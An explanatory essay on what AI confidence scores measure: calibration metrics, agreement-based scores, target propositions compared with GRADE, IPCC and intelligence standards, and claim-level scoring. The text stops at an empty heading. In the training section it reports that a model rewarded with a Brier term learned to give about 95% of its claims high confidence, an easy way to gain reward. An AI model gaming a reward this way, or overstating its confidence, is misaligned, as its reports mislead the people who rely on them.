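# What a Confidence Score Is About When Answers Are Long, Partial or Contestable

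## Calibration and the yes-or-no outcome it needs

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies an AI system's answer and gives the probability that some statement about the answer is true. The statement is usually "this answer is correct". Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to generate new text piece by piece. Their operators use confidence scores to decide which answers to show a reader and which to withhold or send to a person for checking.

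Weather forecasters had to test such numbers long before AI developers did. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on a single day, so it has to be tested over many days. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the strict form of the test to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 required that, for every value t, it should rain on about a share t of the days with forecast t. Confidence scores for answers are calibrated if they meet the same requirement, so that about 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are correct. The target proposition is the statement whose truth the score should predict, the label is the recorded verdict on it, and the grader is whoever or whatever assigns the label.

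### Three measures on one table

Here is an invented test of eight short answers. The last column gives the squared difference between the confidence and the label, where the label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | Label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
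| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Largest moon of Saturn | Rhea | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Year of the Battle of Lepanto | 1573 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Atomic number of tungsten | 76 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The model is overconfident at every confidence level. Three of the four answers at 0.9 are correct (75%), as are one of the two at 0.6 (50%) and neither of the two at 0.2. The model fails even the loosest requirement, that average confidence match overall accuracy, because its average confidence is 0.65 and its accuracy is 0.50.

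Expected calibration error, or ECE, combines these gaps into one number. The standard method sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) also uses this method. Here the gaps are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is (4/8 × 0.15) + (2/8 × 0.10) + (2/8 × 0.20) = 0.15.

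The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average of the last column, 1.44 / 8 = 0.18, and lower is better. Istanbul contributes more than half of the total because squaring results in a large penalty for a confident mistake.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Four correct and four incorrect answers make 16 pairs. The pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, plus half the ties, total 13, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

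These measures can disagree sharply. If the model had given 0.5 to every answer, the ECE would fall to a perfect 0, because half of the answers are correct. But the scores would be useless for picking out the wrong answers, so AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the Brier score would worsen to 0.25. Halving every confidence in the table, by contrast, would not change AUROC at all. A report that gives only one of these figures can hide a serious weakness.

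ECE also needs far more than eight answers, since a bin of two can only show an accuracy of 0, 50 or 100%. A larger test helps, but when a model gives nearly all its answers the same few confidence values, most bins stay nearly empty and the estimate depends on where the tester draws the bin boundaries.

All of these calculations require the label column, and changing a single label can change the results. Mary Ann Evans published *Middlemarch* under the pen name George Eliot. If the grader were a crude program whose stored answer was "Mary Ann Evans", it would mark the model's answer wrong. The model and its confidence scores would be unchanged, but the Brier score would rise from 0.18 to 0.205 and the ECE from 0.15 to 0.275, while AUROC would improve from 0.81 to 0.90. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that AUROC and similar measures require a binary definition of failure.

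### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to answer and then state its confidence, typically from 0 to 100. This works with any commercial model because it requires only text. But it also directly yields only generated text, and the scores are shaped by habits with round numbers. Across six models, Dai and Wang found that each model's three favourite values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model since superseded, gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 made the reports of every model in the comparison better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

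But stated confidence does draw on something inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity researchers can inspect and alter. When they copied the activity at the position just after the answer to a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question before it states a number.

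A confidence score can also come from the probabilities the model gives its own words. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then choosing one. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities gives a score for the answer without asking the model anything further. This score directly measures how expected that particular wording was, which is very different from stated confidence. In Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues could explain only 10% of the variation in stated confidence from token probabilities. The token-based score predicted correctness on trivia questions slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

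Token probabilities have practical drawbacks. Many commercial services don't disclose them. A model can also split probability between two names for the same person, such as "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans". The relationship between probability and correctness can even reverse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested a model with a switchable reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. More probable answers were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

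The remaining common source is agreement. The tester asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. If seven of ten samples say Istanbul, the confidence in Istanbul is 0.7. For free text, a second model usually groups the samples that mean the same thing. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that using the same samples to choose the most common answer and measure its share overstates that share on average, because the answer may have come out on top partly by chance. They instead choose the answer on one batch of samples and measure its frequency on another.

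In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a hybrid called P(True), which asks the model whether its proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Agreement did slightly better on 50 hard science questions, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three methods.

### Agreement is about consistency

Even a perfect measurement of agreement would not show whether the answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Wang and colleagues call such a measurement "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity."

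Chen and colleagues build on this to argue more broadly that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups with no outside information about which group is right. For example, semantic entropy, a widely used score, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how far they spread across the groups. When all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero, which counts as full confidence. The procedure never checks the answers against anything outside the model, so it can't distinguish a mistake the model repeats reliably from knowledge.

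Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores should be judged against correctness, because users need to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and researchers already judge the scores this way. They grant the distinction behind one possible defence, that a score should reflect the model's belief and isn't at fault when that belief is false. Defenders can also cite agreement's high AUROC on standard tests as evidence that it works well enough in practice. But easy cases dominate those averages, and the failures are among confident errors, where a warning matters most.

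The 2026 experiments mostly support this reply. Ding analysed 265,000 sampled answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% self-agreement on 77% of the science cases, and in 48% of those its majority answer was wrong. The samples came from students on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so the 48% is only a rough figure. A small rerun with recorded versions showed the same pattern, with gpt-4.1's answers more consistent than those of the smaller model in its family but no more accurate.

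GPT-4.1 is an old model and not a reasoning model. Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning on two sizes of the Qwen3 model by switching it on and off and changing nothing else. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, which makes agreement between answers worse at exposing errors. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, and on one set of mathematics problems it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. Reasoning also made errors rarer, shrinking the share of problems on which the model was wrong more often than right by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled in the overall benefit of taking a majority vote.

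The point that agreement is not a reliable confidence signal was no longer new by November 2026. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a paper on AI agents, repeats it and states that it does not claim the point as original.

The criticism seems right about agreement but less secure where Chen and colleagues extend it to P(True). Their evidence for the extension is a plot in which the model's internal states for high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate clusters, but a score that tracked the truth closely could produce the same plot. Agreement is still evidence of correctness, since higher agreement went with more correct answers in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, though weakly. Labels are needed to determine how strong that evidence is at a given level of agreement.

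### Calibrated and always wrong

Even when the labels are sound and the score passes the calibration test, the system may be unreliable, because calibration measures only how well the reported confidence matches the outcomes. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error and Brier score are both a perfect 0, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Conversely, a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, 100%.

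Users of the always-wrong model do at least get a warning, but some people disregard warnings, and Kalai and colleagues note that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers. How often a model abstains, or declines to answer, therefore matters separately from its calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. One answered almost everything, with 24% right and 75% wrong. The other abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The first model gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the second, though their accuracy was nearly the same.

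A related kind of calibration can make false statements unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of a model trained only to imitate text. Their proof concerns the calibration of the probabilities the model gives to whole pieces of text, not of a score attached to an answer. If those probabilities are calibrated, the model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. When 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

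### When "correct" has several readings

So far each answer has been a name, a number or a date, but much of what people ask language models has no single right answer. OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions only for questions that have one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that errors are hard to define and measure in responses with multiple vague claims, and they avoid this problem by reasoning about an abstract set of errors. Their 2025 paper suggests counting a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but adds that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

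A short biography of Marie Curie might say that she was born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered polonium and radium with her husband, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904, and was the most important physicist of her generation. The prize year is wrong (it was 1903), and the text leaves out her second Nobel Prize, in chemistry. The last claim is a judgment on which historians of physics could reasonably differ. Splitting the text into claims and checking each one would catch the wrong year, but it would not catch the missing prize or settle the judgment.

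If the whole biography has a confidence of 0.8, its contribution to the Brier score depends on what "correct" means. If it means that most of the factual statements are true, the label is 1 and the answer adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors that the Brier score averages. If it means that the text contains no false statements, or that it mentions everything a reader would need, the label is 0 and the answer adds 0.64.

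## Stating the proposition before asking for a number

The 0.8 score for the Marie Curie biography could be nearly right or badly wrong because nobody had said what it was a probability of. The remedy is to write down the proposition being scored before asking for the number.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a language model whether a patient with pneumonia should get corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation. The answer makes ten factual claims about trial results, doses and side effects, and then recommends the drugs. A target proposition for this answer needs five parts, and the right-hand column shows one way to fill them in.

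| Part | Entry for the pneumonia answer |
|---|---|
| What the score covers | The ten factual claims, without the recommendation |
| What makes the proposition true | All ten claims are true |
| Who decides, and on what evidence | Two hospital pharmacists, using published trials and the drugs' official labels |
| By when | Within 30 days, using only evidence published before the model answered |
| How undecidable cases and abstentions count | The pharmacists leave them out of the calibration test and report how many there were |

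Other entries would be just as legitimate, but leaving an entry blank lets the tester choose the label after seeing the result. The date, for example, matters because a claim that no large trial has compared two doses may be true when the model writes it and false a month later.

The last part is easy to forget, and it can decide whether a score passes its test. Suppose graders check 100 answers that all have a confidence of 0.7. They find 60 correct and 25 incorrect, and can't settle the other 15. If they drop those 15, accuracy is 60 out of 85, or 71%, and the score looks almost perfectly calibrated. If they count them as wrong, accuracy is 60% and the model looks overconfident by ten percentage points. Dropping them also changes the proposition to "this answer is correct, given that graders can reach a verdict." A score for that proposition doesn't help much when a reader's question is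 one whose answer graders couldn't settle.

Abstentions by the model need a similar rule. At the least, the tester should report their number next to the calibration result.

### One answer, four correct scores

Suppose each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true and the claims are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The factual part of the answer then has at least four correct confidence scores.

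| Target proposition | Score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A given claim is true | 0.90 | Assumed |
| All ten claims are true | 0.35 | 0.9¹⁰ |
| At least eight claims are true | 0.93 | 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² |
| The grader accepts the factual part | 0.57 | 0.90 × 0.349 + 0.40 × 0.651 |

The calculation for "at least eight" adds the chances of no false claims, exactly one and exactly two. There are ten ways to pick the one false claim and 45 ways to pick two. The last row assumes a grader who passes 90% of answers with no false claims and 40% of the rest. In real answers, errors often occur together, which would change every score in the table except the first.

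A score that is right for one of these propositions can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a developer has the model report 0.90 as the chance that a given claim is true, but a tester marks each answer correct only if all ten of its claims hold. Over many such answers, the Brier score would be about 0.53. Reporting 0.35 would lower it to 0.23, and even reporting 0.5 every time would give 0.25. The tester would conclude that the model is very overconfident, although 0.90 is right for the developer's proposition.

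The score of 0.57 in the grader's row can mislead in a less obvious way. It would pass a calibration test against that grader's verdicts, because the grader accepts 57% of such answers. But only 55% of the accepted answers are flawless. A doctor who read 0.57 as the chance that all the facts are correct would be too optimistic by 22 points.

None of the four scores covers the recommendation, so it needs its own proposition. Experts may disagree about whether the recommendation is right even when they agree on all ten facts.

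### How GRADE changed what its ratings are about

For years, medical reviewers rated their certainty without a clear statement of what they were certain about. In GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely used system, they rate the evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Under the older definition, a rating in an evidence review expressed confidence that the estimates of the effect "are correct". But if trials suggest that a drug prevents 1.3 strokes per 100 patients, nobody believes the true figure is exactly 1.3. The estimate could only be "correct" in some looser sense, which the definition didn't specify.

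*The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) asks "what exactly is it in which we are rating our certainty". Its answer, which became official GRADE guidance, is that a rating expresses certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold or within a stated range.

They illustrate this with the stroke estimate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.6 to 2.0 strokes prevented per 100 patients. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a panel might recommend it even if it prevents as few as 0.5 strokes per 100. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so certainty is high, provided the trials have no other weaknesses. If the drug also causes 0.5 heart attacks per 100, the panel might want it to prevent at least one stroke per 100. The interval now spans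 the threshold, so certainty falls to moderate even though the stroke data are the same.

Changing the threshold can even reverse the conclusion. Ticagrelor, an anti-clotting drug, may prevent one death a year among 100 typical patients who have had a heart attack. Hultcrantz and colleagues suggest that a rich country might adopt it for a smaller benefit than that, and could be highly certain that the drug is worthwhile. A poor country, where the same money could do more elsewhere, might require at least ten deaths prevented per 100 patients, and so could be highly certain that the drug falls short.

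The first of the ten claims in the pneumonia answer might be that corticosteroids reduce deaths. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, use this case to explain how reviewers should choose the "target of the certainty rating". A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Reviewers who only want to know whether the drugs prevent any deaths don't lower their rating for imprecision, because the interval excludes zero. Reviewers who count five fewer deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important benefit don't lower it either. Those who set that threshold at ten do, because the interval crosses ten. The claim "corticosteroids reduce deaths" therefore covers several propositions, and a single confidence score can't be right for all of them.

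Along with its redefinition, the 2017 paper sorted thresholds by "contextualization", meaning how much of the surrounding treatment decision the raters had weighed in choosing them. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025), known as Guidance 41, kept the definition but dropped these categories, which had led to inconsistencies between papers and confused some users. Reviewers now just state the threshold or range they chose.

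*Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders, defines high certainty as confidence that the true effect lies "close to" the estimate. The definition doesn't specify how close.

The lessons of GRADE apply only partly to AI answers. GRADE ratings are categories rather than probabilities. They also can't be tested against labels, as forecasts can, because researchers never observe a treatment's true effect and only get better estimates of it.

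### Resolution criteria in forecasting

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish questions about future events and collect probabilities from their users. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules the platform will later use to declare the answer yes or no. If the rules don't give an answer, the platform annuls the question and nobody's forecast counts.

Writing good criteria is slow work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web search to do it. One agent reads a text, usually a news article, and proposes rough questions. Another turns each into a full question with defined terms, a time window and a source for determining the outcome. One of the questions was whether at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft would physically arrive in Bulgaria by the end of 2025 (UTC).

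Other agents then rate each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three. It drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499 after this filtering and the removal of duplicates.

The ambiguity check overlaps heavily with the five parts of a target proposition. The agent must determine:

- whether the question defines every key term
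- whether each date has a year and a time zone
- whether a cutoff means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%"
- whether a technicality could produce an outcome contrary to the spirit of the question
- whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The last item is the most useful to borrow, because a grader's label means little if another careful grader would have given a different one. But in this system a model estimates how much the ten people would agree. Bosse and colleagues didn't put the questions to ten people, and they relied on a single expert forecaster to check the outcomes.

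That forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that three needed annulment. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions would need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because their method starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely. They compare this favourably with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions, but the interval includes 8%. Other forecasters rated 149 questions on their wording and interest, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The automated system is probably about as good as human question writers, but the evidence that it is better is weak.

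All three annulments were due to missing data, not unclear wording. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the sources the question allowed did not publish the required data. Missing data can also make it impossible to judge a target proposition for an AI answer. "According to published trials" is not a workable standard if the pharmacists can't access the trials.

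The system also resolves its own questions, and the same hand check found four errors in 100, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%. In two of the four, the system answered yes or no when it should have annulled the question. A rule for undecidable cases does little good if the grader never applies it, and the three agents that did most of the resolving, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Bosse and colleagues used to settle disputes.

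Claims that something did not happen caused particular trouble. If nobody reports an American attack on Greenland, there was no attack. But the lack of search results is weak evidence that the US Treasury did not add five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong. Medical answers contain many negative claims, such as "no trial has found an increased risk of infection". For these, the proposition should state how thoroughly the grader must search before accepting the claim.

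### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

Even a well-specified probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts both have rules for reporting the two separately.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The "likelihood" scale gives the probability of an outcome. The "confidence" scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence for a finding is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. The note warns readers not to treat "confidence" as a probability, so a confidence score corresponds to the IPCC's "likelihood" rather than its "confidence".

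US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. It sets out a likelihood scale and treats confidence in the basis for a judgment separately. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
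| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", while the ranges for American intelligence reports meet only at their endpoints. The 0.35 chance that all ten claims in the pneumonia answer are true would be "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report and "unlikely" in an American intelligence one.

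Scores in the middle of the scale show most clearly why probability and evidence should be kept apart. A model might give 0.5 to one claim because good trials conflict, and 0.5 to another because it has no information about the subject. Both scores could be well calibrated, but the doctor would still want to know the reason for each, because looking up the second claim might settle it in a minute. IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. When a variable is ambiguous or poorly understood, IPCC authors assign no confidence level and instead describe the evidence and the agreement.

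In practice the separation has not worked very well. NIU (2024), an internal critique from the US National Intelligence University based on information up to April 2019, concluded that repeated guidance had never clearly defined confidence levels and that the 2015 directive did not end the confusion. One reason is that the same factors affect both judgments. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. NIU calls this combination nonsensical because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain. The IPCC has had similar problems. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of its special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

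For AI answers, it seems best to keep the confidence score as a plain probability and describe the evidence beside it in words, such as "based on nine trials" or "no source found". A score that combined the two would be untestable, because no later event can make "medium evidence" true or false.

### When the precise question is the wrong one

A proposition can meet all five requirements and still miss what the user wanted to know. The quickest way to make a vague question checkable is to replace it with a different one, and Bosse and colleagues suggested this to their question-writing agent. If the original question is whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent might ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". A crippling naval blockade of Taiwan with no missiles fired would then count as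 a no. They also told the agent that it was desirable to stay faithful to the original question, but that clear resolution and the other quality criteria came first.

Someone selling an AI system has a stronger temptation, because the choice of proposition determines the score. The pneumonia answer gets 0.35 if all ten claims must be true and 0.93 if at least eight must be. If only one must be true, the score is above 0.999999999, but it gives the doctor no useful information. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning" for much the same reason.

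Precise wording is defensible because vagueness doesn't protect the important question either. If nobody defines "war" or "good medical advice", each reader supplies a private definition and no one can show that the score was wrong. ODNI requires analysts to be clear and to be as precise as they can about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. It also forbids them from avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

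GRADE goes further and ties the threshold to what patients want. Guyatt and colleagues recommend using the smallest difference in an outcome that patients consider important, and say this choice should reflect the values of patients or the public. They admit that evidence about those values is usually limited. Reviewers who can't find enough may instead ask whether the treatment has any effect at all, the easier question that critics of precise wording worry about.

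Hultcrantz and colleagues (2017) offer a partial way around this. A panel doesn't always need an exact threshold; it may only need to know whether its decision would change between one end of the plausible range and the other. Their example is a longer course of anti-clotting drugs for heart patients, which might cause zero to four extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year. With the other effects at their best estimates, a panel would narrowly recommend the longer course at zero extra deaths and reject it at four. The threshold must therefore lie within that range, which is enough to lower the certainty rating.

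The same test works for an AI answer. Suppose a false claim about the dose would change what the doctor does, but a false claim about the year of a trial would not. Then "the dose and the listed side effects are correct" is a better proposition to score than "at least eight of the ten claims are true", even if its confidence score is lower. The objection is correct that a precise proposition can be a poor substitute for the real question, but writing it next to the doctor's question at least lets other people see the substitution and argue about it.

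## Scoring single claims

With a single score for the pneumonia answer, the doctor can't tell which of its ten claims to look up. Claim-level confidence gives each claim its own score. The target proposition becomes "this claim is true", and the label is usually 1 or 0. But someone has to decide what counts as a claim and then check each one.

### Five steps on one paragraph

*LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a model-written paragraph about stiff person syndrome, a rare disease that makes muscles rigid. The model rated its confidence in each of the six sentences from 0 to 10. The table below shows those ratings divided by ten, with the sentences split into labelled claims.

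| Sentence | Claims | Confidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The disease is rare; it is neurological; it is autoimmune; it causes progressive stiffness; it causes painful spasms; noise or stress can trigger the spasms | 0.8 | 5 true, 1 undecided |
| 2 | A lack of dopamine causes it; this lack impairs coordination | 0.4 | 2 false |
| 3 | It mainly affects the trunk and limbs; it makes movement difficult; it affects posture | 0.8 | 3 true |
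| 4 | A bacterial infection causes it; doctors commonly treat it with antibiotics | 0.2 | 2 false |
| 5 | Doctors often test for a particular antibody; they often measure electrical activity in the muscles | 0.7 | 2 true |
| 6 | It has no cure; benzodiazepines help; baclofen helps; immunotherapies help | 0.9 | 4 true |

Testers first split an answer into claims, usually with another language model. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and limits each claim to 15 words.

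Each claim must then make sense alone. Nobody can check "it affects posture" until the tester replaces "it" with the name of the disease. Some claims still depend on an earlier one even after such changes. The claim that the lack of dopamine impairs coordination assumes that there is such a lack. If the earlier claim that there is a lack is wrong, both claims fail, and one mistake counts as two errors.

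The next step is to get a confidence for each claim, either by asking the model about each one separately or by sampling more answers and counting how many support the claim. Both are better than copying the sentence's score, which takes the least compute but can be too low for a single claim. If 0.8 is the chance that the whole opening sentence is true, each of its six claims must have at least that chance.

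A grader then checks the claims against evidence. Specialists generally describe the disease as autoimmune, but a careful grader would be undecided if a reference work called its cause unclear. The example leaves out such cases.

Finally, the tester pools the claims and applies the usual measures. Of the 18 decided claims, 14 (78%) are true. With the copied scores, the average confidence is 0.70 and the Brier score is 0.05. Every true claim has a higher score than every false one, so AUROC is a perfect 1. A real test would pool claims from hundreds of answers.

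Zhang and colleagues chose this paragraph to show their method working. Their legal example, on the US Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision about expert evidence, demonstrates it less clearly. The model gave 8 out of 10 to the false statement that the decision made a panel of court-appointed scientists responsible for evaluating such evidence, even though it correctly stated in its own last sentence that this was the trial judge's job.

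### Why claims look worse than answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) is the main comparison of claim scores with answer scores. It covers seven open models, all now old, on biographies and two broader sets of questions. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results.

The researchers tried five ways of scoring a claim. Three ask the model about it, and two look for it in 20 further answers to the same question. The two sampling methods differ in whether they count answers that don't mention the claim. If six of the 20 answers support a claim, none contradicts it and 14 don't mention it, the claim scores 0.3 when all answers count and 1.0 when only those that mention it do. The results for biographies written by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, show that omissions are informative.

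| Scoring method | ECE, claims | ECE, answers | Brier, claims | Brier, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support among all samples | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Model's rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.117 |
| P(True) for the claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.339 | 0.137 |
| Support among samples that mention the point | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.373 | 0.181 |

To assess calibration on whole answers, the researchers averaged the claim scores in each answer and compared that average with the share of its claims that were true. Calibration looked better for answers than for claims in nearly every comparison, and the researchers conclude that a model can appear well calibrated on answers while being poorly calibrated on individual claims.

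The conclusion is right, but part of the result follows from arithmetic. Answers were almost guaranteed to get lower Brier scores than single claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Take an answer with two claims, a true one with confidence 0.1 and a false one with confidence 0.9. The average confidence is 0.5 and half of the claims are true, so the answer's error is zero, although each claim's score is off by 0.9. Within any one answer, the squared error of the averages can never exceed the average squared error of the claims, whatever the model does.

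The claim-level figures are more informative on their own. Even the best single method had an ECE of about 0.10 on biographies. Combining it with the model's own rating, using weights tuned on separate labelled answers, cut ECE to 0.04 for Llama 3 8B and raised AUROC slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Asking the model for a rating and sampling seem to detect partly different errors.

### Training a model to attach the scores

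Sampling 20 answers for every question is slow. LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead trains a model to write a score after each sentence it generates, which made it about 20 times faster than LUQ, an established sampling method.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. For a sentence with confidence c and a factuality rating f, both from 0 to 1, the basic reward is

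1 + [f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)] / R,

where R is a constant that sets the scale. The reward for the whole answer averages this over its sentences. For a false sentence, f is 0 and only log(1 − c) remains, which plunges as c approaches 1.

The published code also stretches the differences and adds a small bonus for true sentences. Raising a score from 9 to 10 then gains less than one point if the sentence is true and loses about 49 points if it is false, so writing 10 instead of 9 increases the expected points only when the model's confidence is above 98%.

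Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, keeping the text fixed so that only the scores could differ. After training, the model's calibration error on one set of questions was 0.025, compared with 0.215 for LUQ, but the rank correlation between confidence and factuality was 0.57 for both. LUQ was not trained on labels, and such training can shift scores to the right level without improving their order. Scores can also have a low calibration error but a poor order, as with the untrained Llama model, which had a calibration error of only 0.06 and a rank correlation of 0.09.

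It is also unclear what LoVeC's scores measure. The fact-checking model rates each sentence from 0 to 10, and a middling rating means the sentence mixes accurate and inaccurate information. A confidence of 0.5 can therefore mean that the sentence has an even chance of being true, or that half of it is certainly wrong. A reader who needs only one half of the sentence can't tell from the score whether that half is wrong.

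*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) avoids this by scoring individual claims. Its system, CURE, has the model reason about the question, list the claims it could make with a confidence for each, and write the answer from that list. The reward for a list is the number of true claims minus 0.6 for every claim on it. A true claim therefore adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. A list that is malformed, off topic or uncheckable gets −1.

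Liu and Wang tried adding a Brier-score term for each claim to this reward, but about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims true, high confidence in everything became an easy way to earn reward. They therefore train the confidence scores first, on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence. They then leave confidence out of the reward during factuality training, so that it doesn't undo the earlier training.

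With Llama 3.1 8B, 84% of CURE's claims were true on FactBench, a set of everyday user questions, against 77% for a rival training method called L2RF. AUROC rose from the original model's 0.54 to 0.67. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from the original model's 46% to 66%, but ECE worsened from 0.12 to 0.19 and AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because a model can get a good ECE by giving every claim a confidence score equal to its average accuracy. That is a fair reason, but an AUROC of 0.67 still means that when a true claim is paired with a false one, the false claim gets the higher score about a third of the time.

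Both systems learn from the verdicts of a fallible grader, which creates problems of its own.

### Confident claims on a false premise

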